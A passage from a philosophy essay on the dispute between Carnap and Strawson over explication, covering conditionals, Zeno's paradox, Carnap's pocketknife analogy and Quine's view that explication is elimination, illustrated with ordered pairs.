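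However, it also creates two difficulties for him. First, more than seventy years after his book, there is still no agreed description of "if", so a philosopher who waits for an accurate one before using a model may wait a long time. Second, Strawson's argument assumes that we can tell the model apart from the description of ordinary usage. If Thomson is right, the table states exactly when ordinary "if" sentences are true, and only what we convey by asserting them remains to be explained. In that case the model is part of the description, and it makes little sense to call one merely ancillary to the other.

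### An object of comparison

Strawson conceded that a constructed concept can be useful as "a model object of linguistic comparison". Schroeder and Preston think such a model helps mainly because its differences from the ordinary concept bring out features of the ordinary concept that we would otherwise overlook. For example, it would be hard to notice that we usually say "if" when we are in doubt about both halves of the sentence, unless we could compare "if" with something like the horseshoe, for which doubt doesn't matter.

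Schroeder and Preston deny that this concession rescues Carnap, since he wanted to replace concepts and not just compare them. That is a fair point, but one can do both. A logician who replaces "if" with ⊃ in proofs can also use the symbol to study the English word.

Ordinary concepts work in very different ways, and Strawson also warned that someone trying to tell these ways apart might be "hindered rather than helped" by attending too closely to the few that a formal system can show. Thomson mentions a case that the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin had noticed: "If you're hungry, there are some biscuits on the sideboard." By the truth table, p ⊃ q is equivalent to "not q ⊃ not p", so this should amount to "If there are no biscuits on the sideboard, you're not hungry." But the speaker means that the biscuits are there whether or not you are hungry, and the "if" clause gives the circumstance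 in which you might want to know about them.

Someone who thinks of every "if" as a horseshoe, or as a horseshoe with something added, could easily miss this. Even Strawson, in the passage that Thomson quotes, describes "if" as marking a step in reasoning, which it does not do in the biscuit sentence. But a logician who knows the equivalence can quickly discover that the sentence is unusual. The model can therefore help us notice a use of "if" when we investigate mismatches, though it can also make us miss one if we explain them away as errors.

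### Explication as an act and as a process

Strawson assumed that a philosopher would describe ordinary usage by reflecting on it. Jonah Schupbach, who drew the distinction between fruitfulness-first and similarity-first explication, proposed experiments instead. One of them tested a formula for how well a hypothesis h explains some evidence e:

strength = (P(h | e) − P(h | not e)) / (P(h | e) + P(h | not e))

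If h has a probability of 60 per cent given e and 20 per cent given that e is false, for instance, its strength is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Schupbach's experiment, participants learned how many black and white balls each of two urns held, and then saw balls drawn from one of the urns without knowing which. After each draw, they marked on a line how well "the balls are coming from urn A" and "the balls are coming from urn B" each explained the results so far. According to Pinder, Schupbach found that this formula came closer on average to people's judgements than any rival measure.

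The experiment shows that an exact concept can be demonstrably close to an ordinary one, which might seem to answer Strawson. Pinder replies that Strawson never denied this. The experiment is a way of finding out how people judge explanations, so Strawson could count it among the extra-systematic remarks and say it shows how much explication depends on them.

Whether that would be a criticism of explication depends on what we count as part of explication. If explication is just the act of replacing one concept with another, then comparing the two concepts may justify the act but is not part of it, and Strawson can say that the comparison solved the problem and the explication did not. But suppose explication is a process whose steps include clarifying the old concept, constructing a new one that meets Carnap's four requirements, and making the replacement. We can't tell whether the new concept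 is similar enough without comparing it with the old one, so the comparison is also one of the steps. Pinder points out that Strawson's objection then looks confused, because we can't show that a process is unimportant by showing that part of it is important.

Carnap can be quoted on both sides. In his example of salt, the explication comes only after the clarification, which suggests that explication is a separate act. But he also insisted on the clarification, and would hardly have accepted that someone who constructed an explicatum without looking at the explicandum was following his method.

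Thinking of explication as a process is a good reply to anyone who accuses explicators of ignoring ordinary usage. It does less to answer Strawson, and Pinder does not rely on it, calling the question of where an explication begins and ends little more than "theoretical bookkeeping". Strawson was asking what the new concept contributes, and that question remains whatever we call the whole procedure. Similarly, if a treatment consists of a pill and a week in bed, and patients recover just as well with the week in bed alone, calling rest part of the treatment does not show that the pill helps.

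The new concept helped a little in the case of John. It pointed to the suspicious step, but a patient person who had never seen the horseshoe symbol (⊃) could have reached the same diagnosis. It helped more with Hempel's paradox about confirmation. Ordinary words are enough to separate the two senses of "confirm", but the solution also requires the step from "E confirms E" to "E confirms 'E and H'" to be sound when "confirms" means "raises the probability of". A one-line calculation shows that it is. The probability of "E and H" is P(E) × P(H | E). Given E, it becomes P(H | E), which is larger as long as E was not already certain and does not rule H out.

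It would be hard to establish this just by describing how people use "confirm", because their ordinary judgements about such an odd case might well be unreliable. The philosopher Patrick Maher goes further and argues that a proof about a precise concept can itself be evidence about the vague one. Strawson was right that we must explain in ordinary words which sense of "confirm" the calculation concerns before we can apply it to Hempel's puzzle, but that explanation would not have shown that the step was sound.

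## Carnap's reply and how well it answers Strawson

Carnap replied in "P. F. Strawson on Linguistic Naturalism". He wrote that he was "firmly convinced" that an explication in a technical language could help to solve a philosophical problem, and he took Strawson to deny this. Pinder points out that Strawson objected only to replacing the troublesome concept with one made for science. Carnap was therefore partly defending a claim that Strawson had not attacked, but several of Carnap's points do bear on the objection.

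Strawson had also attributed to Carnap the view that we can't really take philosophical perplexities seriously. Carnap replied, as quoted in Kienzler's *Carnap’s Conception of Philosophy* (2012), that if he had thought so, he would not have given "the greater part of [his] life's work" to trying to solve or clarify them. That answers the charge, but one can take a question seriously and still answer a different one. Carnap was well aware of this danger. In his dissertation on space, he distinguished three meanings of the word to show that most controversies about the nature of space were pointless, because the disputants, as he later wrote, had "talked about entirely different subjects".

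Part of the disagreement was about words. In *The Carnap-Grice Conversation (cf. The Carnap-Strawson Conversation)*, an informal summary of the exchange, J. L. S. (2010) reports Carnap's complaint that Strawson had overlooked clarification, the informal stage that Carnap put before explication. So if Strawson said that replacing a concept does not clarify it, Carnap could agree and reply that he had asked for clarification separately. But he asked for very little of it. A few examples can show which sense of "warm" we mean, but they won't explain why the argument about the plate seemed sound.

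### The continuum of concepts

Carnap objected that Strawson assumed a sharp separation between everyday and scientific concepts, where there is only a continuum. Clock time is a good example of a concept in between. Carnap mentioned "at 4:30 P.M." as an exact expression that had passed into everyday language, along with "temperature" and with "speed" as a quantity. People once managed with expressions like "late in the afternoon", but now almost everyone uses exact clock times as well, and it would be silly to ask whether these are really scientific or everyday.

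Schroeder and Preston think the complaint has no basis. Strawson contrasted "pre-scientific concepts" with "scientifically exact and fruitful concepts", and Carnap drew much the same contrast whenever he distinguished an explicandum from its explicatum. Both can treat the difference as a matter of degree. There is no sharp line between hills and mountains, but Everest is still a mountain. Schroeder and Preston add that almost everybody uses the concepts of knowledge, truth, identity, justice and virtue, which are among those that most concern philosophers.

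Carnap's examples support a better point than the one about continuity, namely that an exact concept can come to serve many everyday purposes. Strawson said that the language of science could not supplant the language of the kitchen, the law courts and the novel, but clock time has supplanted a good deal of it. Witnesses say "at 4:30 P.M." in court, and so do characters in novels.

Clock time has not replaced our sense of how long things take. Suppose a dull lecture and a good dinner each last an hour, but the lecture seems much longer. Looking at a clock won't help someone who wonders how one hour can be longer than another, since the puzzle arises only because the clock gives both events the same length. The solution is presumably that "longer" sometimes refers to measured time and sometimes to how time feels, and we can't say this without talking about how time feels. So even where an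 explicatum has been a great success in everyday life, we have kept the older way of talking beside it, and we need both to solve the puzzle.

### Zeno and knowing how to use a word

Carnap also disputed Strawson's belief that the people who raise philosophical problems know very well how to use the concepts in question. He wrote that they believe they know, but "often deceive themselves". Ordinary usage may serve them well most of the time and still lead, in certain critical contexts, to unanswerable questions or even contradictions. A philosopher can then help by showing them that something is wrong with how they use the expressions. Carnap's example was Zeno, whose paradoxes he traced to a "misinterpretation of the expressions describing motion".

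In one of these paradoxes, to cross a room you first have to get halfway, then cover half of what remains, and so on without end. It seems that nobody could get through infinitely many stages in a finite time, so nobody ever crosses a room.

The exact concept of the sum of an infinite series helps here. Suppose the room is two metres wide and you walk at one metre per second. The stages take 1 second, 1/2 second, 1/4 second and so on. After ten stages you have been walking for about 1.998 seconds. The running total never reaches 2, but it gets as close to 2 as we like if we count enough stages. Mathematicians define the sum of an infinite series as the number that the running totals approach in this way, so the sum of this one is 2. The mistake was to think that infinitely many stages must take infinitely long.

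Common sense would have been a poor substitute for the definition. It is tempting to say that the total is finite because the stages get shorter and shorter. But the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... also get smaller and smaller, and their running totals eventually pass any number you choose. To see why one series has a finite sum and the other doesn't, we need something more exact than the everyday idea of adding things up. This is a much better example for Carnap than warmth and temperature, because the new concept lets us state Zeno's argument, find the false step, and see why it tempted us. (Adding stages without end would take infinitely long if they were all the same length.)

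Schroeder and Preston object that Carnap blamed the wrong thing. A philosopher misinterpreted the expressions for motion, while people who used them unreflectively in ordinary contexts had no such trouble. If a concept causes problems in a context where philosophers have put it, that does not show that the concept is defective, or that people who use it successfully elsewhere only think they can. Schroeder and Preston say Carnap missed a distinction familiar since the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. One can know a word's meaning, in the sense of being able to use and understand it, without being able to give a correct account of that meaning. Most English speakers use "the" correctly all their lives, but very few could state the rules.

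The distinction is a good one, and Carnap was wrong if he meant that people who get into philosophical difficulties don't know how to use their words. But he needed only the weaker claim that people who use a concept well may still go wrong when they reason with it in unusual cases. Zeno's readers find his steps plausible too, including those who never had trouble describing a walk across a room. Strawson could hardly disagree, since on his account philosophical problems typically arise when competent speakers reflect on familiar concepts and feel driven to an unacceptable conclusion.

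However, the weaker claim does not favour Carnap's method over Strawson's. To show people what is wrong with their use of an expression, a philosopher has to find out how they use it, which is the work Strawson recommended.

Schroeder and Preston also doubt that one could design concepts that cause no philosophical trouble in any context. They cite Hans-Johann Glock, who thinks it is nearly impossible to devise a formal language that lets people do science but prevents them from formulating metaphysical questions. Zeno's paradox gives this some support. You may accept that the stages take two seconds in total and still wonder how anyone can reach the end of a series that has no last stage. The definition of a sum doesn't answer that question, because it only specifies which number to assign to the series.

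### Replacement for particular purposes

Antony Eagle objected that Carnap's method suggests that the old concept is no longer important once there is a successful explicatum. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, answered with passages from Carnap's reply to Strawson. Carnap advised using the explicatum "whenever greater precision in communication is desired". He observed that some explicata enter everyday language while others stay mainly in technical contexts. He also wrote that a constructionist, a philosopher who explicates concepts, might propose a rule for an everyday word "in certain philosophical contexts (not in contexts of everyday life)".

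This evidence seems conclusive. It would also have been an odd thing for Carnap to want. As Maher says, we could not replace every remark like "John will probably be late" with an exact figure, and we should not want to.

Carnap's example of such a rule was to use "or" only in the non-exclusive sense, in which "A or B" is true if both A and B are true, and not in the exclusive sense, in which exactly one of them must be true. Suppose an old statute punishes an offence with "a fine or imprisonment", and a judge wants to impose both. Legislators could adopt Carnap's rule for all future statutes so that the question doesn't come up again, but this wouldn't help the defendant's lawyer, who wants to know what "or" means in the statute already in force. Strawson's puzzled person is in the lawyer's position and can't solve the problem by adopting a rule.

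Strawson already knew that Carnap did not propose to abolish ordinary concepts. Maher points out that Strawson described Carnap's method as replacing a concept "for *certain* purposes" (Strawson's emphasis). So this part of Carnap's reply corrects a misreading that Strawson did not make.

It also makes Carnap's main claim harder to defend. In Maher's summary, Carnap held that explication gives us improved concepts that serve the same purposes as the ordinary ones that created the puzzles, and that we solve the puzzles by using the new concepts in the problematic contexts. Schroeder and Preston reply that if the new concept replaces the old one only for some purposes, it does not serve all the same purposes. Carnap's claim then depends on whether the new concept serves the purposes that gave rise to the puzzle. "Temperature" serves many of the purposes of "warm", but not that of reporting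 how a plate feels to Luke, which is the purpose that gave rise to the puzzle about the plate.

De Benedetto (2023), in *Carnap's Geometrical Methodology*, finds a more interesting idea in the reply, namely that a concept is exact or inexact only relative to a task. "Late in the afternoon" is exact enough for telling a neighbour when the post usually comes. "At 4:30 P.M." is exact enough for meeting a friend, but too inexact for deciding who won a sprint. On this view, explicators replace a concept that is inadequate for some task with one that is more adequate for it, and don't object to vagueness as such.

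This partly answers another of Schroeder and Preston's complaints, that explicators assume vagueness is a problem and never ask whether a vague concept might be exactly what we need. But it also requires the explicator to say what the task is. If the task is to understand why the argument about the plate seemed sound, "temperature" is not the more adequate concept, however precisely we measure it.

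De Benedetto adds that the replacement is always partial, because we need the old concept to judge how well the explication has succeeded. Someone who didn't know what people ordinarily mean by adding things up could learn the mathematicians' definition of an infinite sum, but couldn't say whether it was a good one. This seems right, but Pinder's distinction between full and partial explication still holds. Physicists can stop using "warmer" altogether in their theories and still use it when they discuss whether temperature was a good replacement. Strawson's objection is then that a puzzle about warmth has to be addressed in that discussion, where people still use the ordinary concept, rather than within the theory.

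### The pocketknife and the microtome

In his best-known argument in the reply, Carnap compared a natural language to a "crude, primitive pocketknife, very useful for a hundred different purposes". For some of these purposes, special tools work better, such as chisels, cutting machines and the microtome, which cuts slices of tissue thin enough to examine under a microscope. If the pocketknife produces defective work, we try to find out why, and then we use it more skilfully, replace it for that purpose with a more suitable tool, or invent a new one. Carnap thought Strawson's thesis was like saying that someone who uses a special tool evades the problem of using the cruder tool correctly. Nobody, he said, would make that criticism of a bacteriologist who uses a microtome.

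Maher agrees that nobody would criticize a bacteriologist for using a microtome instead of a pocketknife, but only because the bacteriologist isn't trying to learn how to use a pocketknife. The person Strawson described, who wants to understand an ordinary concept, is like someone who does want to learn that, and Carnap offers nothing to that person.

So the analogy holds when we use a concept to find out about something else. Suppose doctors want to know whether smoking causes lung cancer, and the everyday concept of a cause is too crude to separate the effects of smoking from those of city air. They can adopt a sharper concept without evading a question about the word "cause", because their question was about smoking. The same holds for the astronomers who redefined "planet" to classify what they had found. Pinder thinks the analogy can hold within philosophy too, for example if someone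 wants an orderly classification of the states of mind related to knowledge and belief. It fails for the puzzle about the plate and the argument about dreaming, at least as Strawson understood them, because there we are trying to understand the ordinary concept itself.

Maher's own example is harder to place. We want to know whether some evidence makes a hypothesis more probable. Say that a juror wonders whether a smudged fingerprint makes it more probable that the accused was in the room. She is interested in the accused, not in the concept of probability, so it looks as though she needs only a good tool. A statistician defines a mathematical function, calculates its value with and without the fingerprint, and reports that the value went up. But the juror asked whether it was more probable in the ordinary sense, and she doesn't yet know whether a rise in the function's value means that.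 Maher's complaint is that Carnap never explained how she could get from one to the other. (Maher went on to propose a way of doing so.)

Carnap's analogy between concepts and cutting tools makes his position look easier to defend than it is, even when the concept is only a tool. A bacteriologist can examine a slice of tissue under the microscope without asking whether it was cut with a pocketknife or a microtome. But an answer stated with a new concept is a different statement from one stated with the old concept, so someone has to work out whether it answers the original question.

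To work this out, the explicator has to understand the old concept well, so Maher concludes that an explicator cannot dismiss problems about ordinary language. Pinder makes a similar point using the analogy. Even if we somehow learned about pocketknives by using a microtome, we would first need to know in detail how using one relates to using the other.

Carnap has a partial defence, because people who ask about a concept don't always care about the concept. Someone troubled by the argument about dreaming may want to know whether she can rely on her eyes when she drives home. If so, learning how reliable human vision is will help her more than an account of how we use "know", and she may then lose interest in the puzzle. Maher claims only that "in many cases" our purpose is to resolve a problem about an ordinary concept. There must also be many cases in which it isn't. But it is for her to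 say which case she is in. If she trusts her eyes completely and still can't see what is wrong with the argument, offering her statistics about vision changes the subject.

Carnap's pocketknife analogy contains most of what Strawson wanted. Before we replace the knife, we "try to discover the cause of the failure", which is a diagnosis, and one of the remedies is to "use the knife more skillfully", which is roughly what the Oxford philosophers recommended. But Carnap and Strawson disagreed about the purpose of the diagnosis. The bacteriologist wants to know why the knife tore the tissue so that she can get a better slice, and if she gets a microtome first, she no longer needs to know. Strawson's puzzled person wants only to find out what went wrong.

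### Linguistic naturalism

The "naturalism" in Carnap's title concerns natural languages such as English, not the natural sciences. He called philosophers like Strawson naturalists because they hoped to resolve philosophical problems by studying the languages people already speak.

According to J. L. S., Carnap sharply criticised the naturalists for clinging to familiar forms of expression and not tolerating new ones, though he was careful to exempt Strawson. The exemption was fair, because Strawson had no objection to new expressions in science and agreed that a new concept could be useful for comparison in philosophy. Even if the criticism applies to others, it does not affect his argument.

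Carnap had long advocated tolerance about language. Kienzler quotes the end of an essay that Carnap wrote at about the same time as *Logical Foundations of Probability*, in which he asked that specialists in any field be free to use whatever forms of expression seemed useful to them. He trusted that their work would eventually eliminate the useless ones. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to forbid a philosopher to introduce a new concept of knowledge. But Strawson denied that introducing a new concept solves a problem about the old one, and tolerance about languages does not settle whether he was right.

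Carnap ended his reply on a conciliatory note. Schroeder and Preston, who side with Strawson on most of the dispute, think Carnap was "quite right to be ecumenical". They distinguish two ways of becoming clearer, changing our concepts and changing our view of the concepts we have, and consider neither obviously superior. If somebody improves a concept, other people can benefit without repeating the work. For example, a student can learn the definition of an infinite sum without ever having worried about Zeno's paradoxes. But if the trouble lies in our view of a concept, each of us has to see the problem and work through it personally.

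That division of labour is reasonable, provided that we don't mistake one task for the other. A new concept may spare the next generation a puzzle, which is worth doing, but it does little to help people who are already puzzled. Carnap was in a good position to accept this, because he had given up trying to define philosophy. Elsewhere in the same volume he wrote that none of his explications of the word "philosophy" had fully satisfied him, and that it seemed better to leave it without sharp boundaries. If so, we don't need to decide whether Strawson's perplexities are the typical philosophical problems. They are one sort of philosophical problem, and explication alone does not solve them.

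### Disguised reforms

Some of Carnap's allies were less conciliatory. In 1961, after Carnap had finished his reply but before it appeared, Grover Maxwell and Carnap's former Vienna Circle colleague Herbert Feigl published "Why Ordinary Language Needs Reforming". They suspected that much of what passed for analysis of ordinary usage was really reform. Manley Thompson responded with "When Is Ordinary Language Reformed?", and Richard Rorty later reprinted both papers in his anthology *The Linguistic Turn*.

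Ordinary-language philosophers had been making the same accusation against other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norman Malcolm, an American follower of Wittgenstein, made it against philosophers who said we can never be certain of anything we learn from experience. He thought they were covertly suggesting that we reserve the word "certain" for logic and mathematics, and presenting this suggestion as a discovery about certainty. Malcolm objected to passing off a new use of a word as the ordinary one, because a philosopher who does this is talking about something different without saying so. He did not want to prohibit new uses.

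If Maxwell and Feigl were right, Malcolm's fellow ordinary-language philosophers sometimes changed the subject too, though it is hard to tell when. In 1958 the philosopher Benson Mates asked how anyone could verify a statement about ordinary usage. Stanley Cavell answered that such statements concern what people can or ought to say, not what they do say, and that any member of a linguistic community is as well qualified as any other to make them, though anyone may be mistaken. This answer makes description rather hard to distinguish from reform. When Strawson wrote that "if p then q" requires the step from p to q to be reasonable, he meant to describe the English word. But if James Thomson was right that people would not call "If Napoleon is alive, Oxford is in France" false, then Strawson had in effect proposed a stricter use of "if" than the one we have.

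If some descriptions of ordinary usage are themselves improved versions of it, the contrast between description and explication is weaker than Strawson supposed. This matters most for his second argument, which gives accurate description of ordinary usage the main role and the exact model a secondary one. It doesn't help Carnap with the first argument, because the subject still changes, whether a philosopher changes it by accident while describing a word or openly by defining a new one.

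Thompson's title raises a different difficulty for reformers. A proposal does not change a language until people adopt it. English speakers have adopted "at 4:30 P.M.", so a person who asks what time the train leaves is already using the exact concept, and an exact answer does not change the subject. They have not adopted any philosopher's definition of "know". Until they do, people who ask whether they know that they are awake are using the word in its old sense, and a philosopher who answers in a new sense should tell them so.

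## Quine's defence: dropping the troublesome concept

Strawson complained that a puzzle disappears from view when a philosopher replaces the concept that gave rise to it. W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), thought that making a puzzle disappear was often the right way to deal with it. He argued that if we can get everything we wanted from a concept in some other way, we can drop the concept, along with any puzzle that arises only when we use it.

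Quine (1908–2000) dedicated *Word and Object* to Carnap, "Teacher and Friend". The book came out three years before Strawson's essay, but Quine clearly had Strawson's outlook in mind. He criticised Oxford philosophers who made it their business to examine the irregularities of ordinary language, and he cited Strawson's *Introduction to Logical Theory* when he mentioned people who called Russell's paraphrase of "The F is G" wrong.

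### The ordered pair

Quine took the ordered pair as his model for explication in general. An ordered pair lets mathematicians treat two things, taken in a certain order, as one thing. They can then treat fatherhood, for example, as a set (a collection regarded as a single object) of pairs such as ⟨Abraham, Isaac⟩, with the father first. The order matters because Isaac was not Abraham's father. A plain set of the two men would lose the order, since {Abraham, Isaac} and {Isaac, Abraham} are the same set.

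Martin Gustafsson's *Quine on Explication and Elimination* (2006) describes the trouble that followed. Pairs seemed indispensable to science, but many philosophers thought we could not rely on them until somebody explained what an ordered pair really is. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce answered that it is a mental diagram made of two images, with one symbol attached that means "First" and another that means "Second". Quine thought it better to admit that mathematicians had never given the phrase a full meaning. They had introduced it on purpose, and required only one thing of it:

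If ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨z, w⟩, then x = z and y = w.

In other words, two pairs are the same only if they have the same first item and the same second item. In 1914 the mathematician Norbert Wiener found sets that meet this condition, and Kazimierz Kuratowski later found simpler ones. For the pair ⟨1, 2⟩ the sets are:

- Wiener: {{1}, {2, ∅}}
- Kuratowski: {{1}, {1, 2}}

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set, which has no members. (Quine tidied Wiener's definition a little. In the form that the mathematical blog The Universe of Discourse (2022) gives, the set is {{{1}, ∅}, {{2}}}.)

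Kuratowski's definition meets the condition because we can recover both items of a pair, in the right order, from the set that represents it. The first item is whatever belongs to every member of the set. In {{1}, {1, 2}} this is 1, which belongs to both {1} and {1, 2}. The second item is whatever else belongs to one of the members, which here is 2. If there is nothing else, both items are the same, since ⟨1, 1⟩ is {{1}, {1, 1}}, which is just {{1}}. The method works for any x and y, so one set can never represent two different pairs.

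### Differences that don't matter

Wiener's and Kuratowski's definitions of the ordered pair conflict. For example, "Some member of ⟨1, 2⟩ contains both 1 and 2" is true on Kuratowski's definition, because {1, 2} is a member, and false on Wiener's. The Universe of Discourse points out that the definitions also differ when the two items are the same, since Kuratowski's set then has only one member and Wiener's still has two.

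Quine noted that if we want only pairs of whole numbers, we can do without sets of this kind and identify ⟨x, y⟩ with the number 2ˣ × 3ʸ, or 3ˣ × 2ʸ, or x + (x + y)². The pair ⟨1, 2⟩ is then 18, 12 or 10. Each choice meets the condition. For example, 18 is 2 × 3 × 3, so we can recover 1 and 2 by counting the 2s and 3s. But ⟨1, 2⟩ is divisible by 9 only on the first choice.

Quine thought it was a mistake to ask which definition is right. They all are, because they meet the one condition and differ only in features that nobody wanted pairs for. He called these features "don't-cares", borrowing the term from computer engineers. An engineer who designs a circuit to display the digits 0 to 9 doesn't care what it would display for 12, so can choose whatever makes the circuit simplest.

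Quine denied that an explication has to uncover what people meant all along. On his view, we decide which uses of an unclear expression make it worth keeping, find something clear that serves those uses, and accept whatever else follows from the choice. Gottlob Frege, for instance, in effect identified the number 2 with the set of all two-membered sets, and critics objected that numbers don't have members. John von Neumann later identified 2 with {0, 1}. "1 is a member of 2" is true on von Neumann's definition and false on Frege's, but arithmetic is the same on both. Quine held that the whole numbers need only form an infinite series in which each has only finitely many before it. He thought we could use Frege's numbers for one purpose and von Neumann's for another.

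Whether a feature is a don't-care depends on what we are doing, so somebody may have a reason to care about a difference that most people ignore. In his paper *On ordered pairs*, Quine observed that in Russell's theory of types, which sorts objects into levels, Kuratowski's pair is two levels higher than the things paired. Anyone working within that theory has to keep track of this.

### Explication is elimination

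Quine concluded that "explication is elimination". Once we have sets that do everything we wanted pairs to do, we don't need a further, mysterious kind of object, and the question "What is an ordered pair?" no longer needs an answer. He thought that many philosophical problems could be dropped in the same way. They are "purely verbal", in his sense, if they arise from usages that we can replace with others that cause no such trouble.

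Quine found it ironic that philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, who had wanted to dissolve philosophical problems, objected to explications as departures from ordinary usage. He thought that we show a problem is purely verbal by showing how to avoid the usage that causes it.

Quine's own list of successes includes the word "nothing", which causes trouble when we treat it too much like a name. In an old joke, nothing is better than eternal happiness, and a ham sandwich is better than nothing, so a ham sandwich is better than eternal happiness. We can avoid "nothing" by saying that there isn't anything better than eternal happiness, and that having a ham sandwich is better than not having anything to eat. Nobody would draw the conclusion from these premises, because they no longer seem to mention the same thing. This removes the puzzle and also explains it, since we can see that the argument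 depended on treating "nothing" as the name of something that ranks between happiness and sandwiches. Strawson could not object to this. But the explanation convinces us because we recognise the new sentences as what we had meant by the old ones, which we couldn't do without knowing how we ordinarily use "nothing".

With ordered pairs, nobody needed any such explanation. The replacement was a complete success because mathematicians could state in full what they wanted pairs for, and they wanted nothing else from them. Quine conceded that his example was unusual in how fully the requirement could be stated, calling it "preternaturally succinct and explicit". He also suggested that nobody had accused Wiener of falsifying the ordinary notion of an ordered pair perhaps only because "ordered pair" is not ordinary language. This concedes more than it seems to, because Strawson was concerned with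 concepts that belong to ordinary language.

### When people disagree about the job

Quine also listed "if" among his successes because, he said, we can in general use a truth function like the horseshoe instead. We can do so in mathematical proofs, but suppose the postcard from Rapallo turns out to be a hoax and we are wondering where to look for John. Anyone who accepted "If John is not in Rapallo, he is in the Shetlands" would now look for him there. The corresponding sentence with the horseshoe gives us no reason to go anywhere, since we believed it only because we thought he was in Rapallo. We use "if" to plan for cases in which we turn out to be wrong, and we cannot use the horseshoe for that.

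Physicists wanted a concept of warmth for stating laws, so they could treat how things feel to the skin as a don't-care, but Jessica and Luke, who disagreed about whether the plate was warm, could not. A follower of Quine could offer them two replacements for "warm", namely "temperature" and "feels warm to". They could then say without contradiction that the plate has one temperature but feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Kemp (2023), in *Carnap, Quine, and Williamson*, similarly suggests replacing "big" with "bigger than" to avoid puzzles about where bigness begins.

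When I touch a plate and call it warm, I seem to be describing the plate, in a way that other people can dispute, and I do so by touch alone. Saying that it feels warm to me leaves others little to dispute, and stating its temperature takes more than touch. Neither replacement combines both features, and it was this combination that gave rise to the puzzle. The two new expressions do everything we wanted if the combination was just a convenience, but not if it was part of what we wanted from "warm". Strawson and Quine could disagree about which it was even if they agreed on all the facts about the plate.

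"Know" is harder still, because we use it for so many things. We use it to pick out people worth asking, to say that we can stop checking, and to blame people ("You knew the brakes were faulty"). The reliabilist concept, on which knowledge depends on whether a reliable process produced the belief, suits the first use well. But suppose I hold one ticket in a million-ticket lottery that has been drawn, and I haven't heard the result. If I believe that I have lost, I have formed my belief in a way that is right 999,999 times in a million, so on a simple version of the reliabilist concept I know that I have lost. Most of us would say that I don't know yet, and would think me foolish to throw the ticket away. A philosopher who treats our reluctance to say "know" here as a don't-care ignores how we use the word to decide whether to check.

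The sceptic who argues that I might be dreaming will make the same complaint more forcefully. The sceptic thinks that knowing something just is having ruled out possibilities of that kind. Someone who replaces "know" with a concept that doesn't require this, and calls the requirement a don't-care, has assumed rather than shown that the sceptic is wrong.

*On quine on philosophical analysis* (2002) traces the difficulty to Quine's assumption that we can control the work language performs. This diagnosis seems right for "know", which nobody introduced for a stated purpose. In *Analysis and Elimination*, Simpson defends Quine's slogan and emphasises that the concepts philosophers analyse are vague to varying degrees. This vagueness helps Quine against anyone who demands an exact match, since a vague concept gives us nothing exact to match. But it also makes it less likely that we could list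 everything we want from the concept.

Quine's own view of who decides what counts as a don't-care favours Strawson more than one might expect. *Quine on Explication* (Raab 2021) concludes from other parts of *Word and Object* that a paraphrase must serve the purposes of the person who uttered the original sentence, and that this person judges whether it does. Quine wrote that we can't paraphrase an opponent's sentences for him and then hold him to the consequences, but must ask him which exact sentences he is prepared to offer. By this rule, a physicist can drop "warm" from physics without consulting anybody, but can't tell Jessica and Luke that they never wanted anything from "warm" except temperature.

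### How Quine differed from Carnap

Quine said in a footnote that Carnap already saw explication in the same way. Gustafsson disagrees in *Carnap och Quine om explikation som filosofisk metod* (2007, in Swedish), and finds the most important difference in how each would describe zoologists' decision to stop calling whales fish. For Carnap, the zoologists had changed a rule of language. Quine recognised no difference in principle between changing a rule and changing a belief. On his view, people used to accept the sentence "Whales are fish" and now do better to deny it, and insisting that they must have either changed a concept or given up a factual belief relies on a distinction that science doesn't need.

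Carnap and Quine also differed about questions of existence, such as whether there are sets, or minds that are not physical. According to Gustafsson, Carnap thought that these questions have no factual content, that explication helps us see this, and that only the practical question of which language to adopt remains. Quine thought that they were good scientific questions, which explication helps us answer. For example, he argued that whatever we explain by supposing that people have non-physical mental states, we could explain just as well by supposing that they have certain bodily states. Since the bodily states exist anyway, he saw no reason to add the others.

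Quine's answer to the question about minds makes other questions pointless. Philosophers have long asked how a non-physical mind could move a physical body. Gustafsson says that, on Quine's view, this is like asking how witches fly. The question makes sense, but we have no reason to worry about it once we stop believing in witches.

Quine's case for this explication is much weaker than his case for ordered pairs. He admitted that he had no new sentence to replace "Jones is in pain". Instead, we keep the old sentence and take it to be about a bodily state. Österblom's *Broadening Explication* (2025) cites Gustafsson's remark that neurology has no counterpart to Wiener or Kuratowski, who each defined ordered pairs as sets.

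Raab thinks that Quine and Carnap also used explication for different purposes. Carnap wanted to advance science, whereas Quine, in Raab's view, wanted a test for choosing between theories, under which an adequate theory must supply a substitute for every noun worth keeping. Carnap's followers can also improve a concept repeatedly, going from "warm" to "warmer" to temperature. Quine's substitutes already belong to an exact notation, so on Raab's account there is nothing further to explicate. This account doesn't fit all of Quine's examples, since "if" and "nothing" are not troublesome nouns like "ordered pair". Raab suggests that Quine may sometimes have had Carnap's broader notion in mind.

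The difference over fish matters to Strawson's charge because accusing someone of changing the subject requires a distinction between giving a new answer to a question and replacing the question. If there is no difference in principle between changing our concepts and changing our beliefs, that distinction isn't sharp either. Carnap couldn't have used this defence, because he needed the distinction too. Strawson and his colleague Paul Grice had defended a closely related distinction against Quine in 1956, and Justus remarks on how similar Strawson's and Carnap's responses to Quine were.

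Strawson's charge of changing the subject can survive as a matter of degree. Quine himself wrote that our words go on making sense through changes of theory because "we warp usage gradually enough to avoid rupture". Whether or not reclassifying whales changed the subject, a physiology textbook is far from what Strawson's man wanted when he said, with a sigh, that he wished he understood the human heart.

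### Avoidance and diagnosis

Even if Quine is right that nobody has changed the subject, Strawson would still have said that avoiding a puzzle is different from finding out what went wrong, which he required of any solution. If the puzzle about the plate goes away when we stop using "warm", we learn that it had something to do with the way we use "warm", but not why it arose. Justus's summary of Strawson's complaint, that desertion is not illumination, fits Quine's method even better than Carnap's, since Quine openly recommended eliminating the troublesome expression.

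Quine could reply that we don't usually ask for more. Mathematicians once relied on infinitesimals, quantities infinitely close to zero and yet distinct from one another. Quine called the idea absurd, although the calculus that used it gave true and valuable results. In the nineteenth century Karl Weierstrass showed how to restate the calculus using only ordinary numbers, so mathematicians could drop infinitesimals without first explaining why the idea had seemed acceptable.

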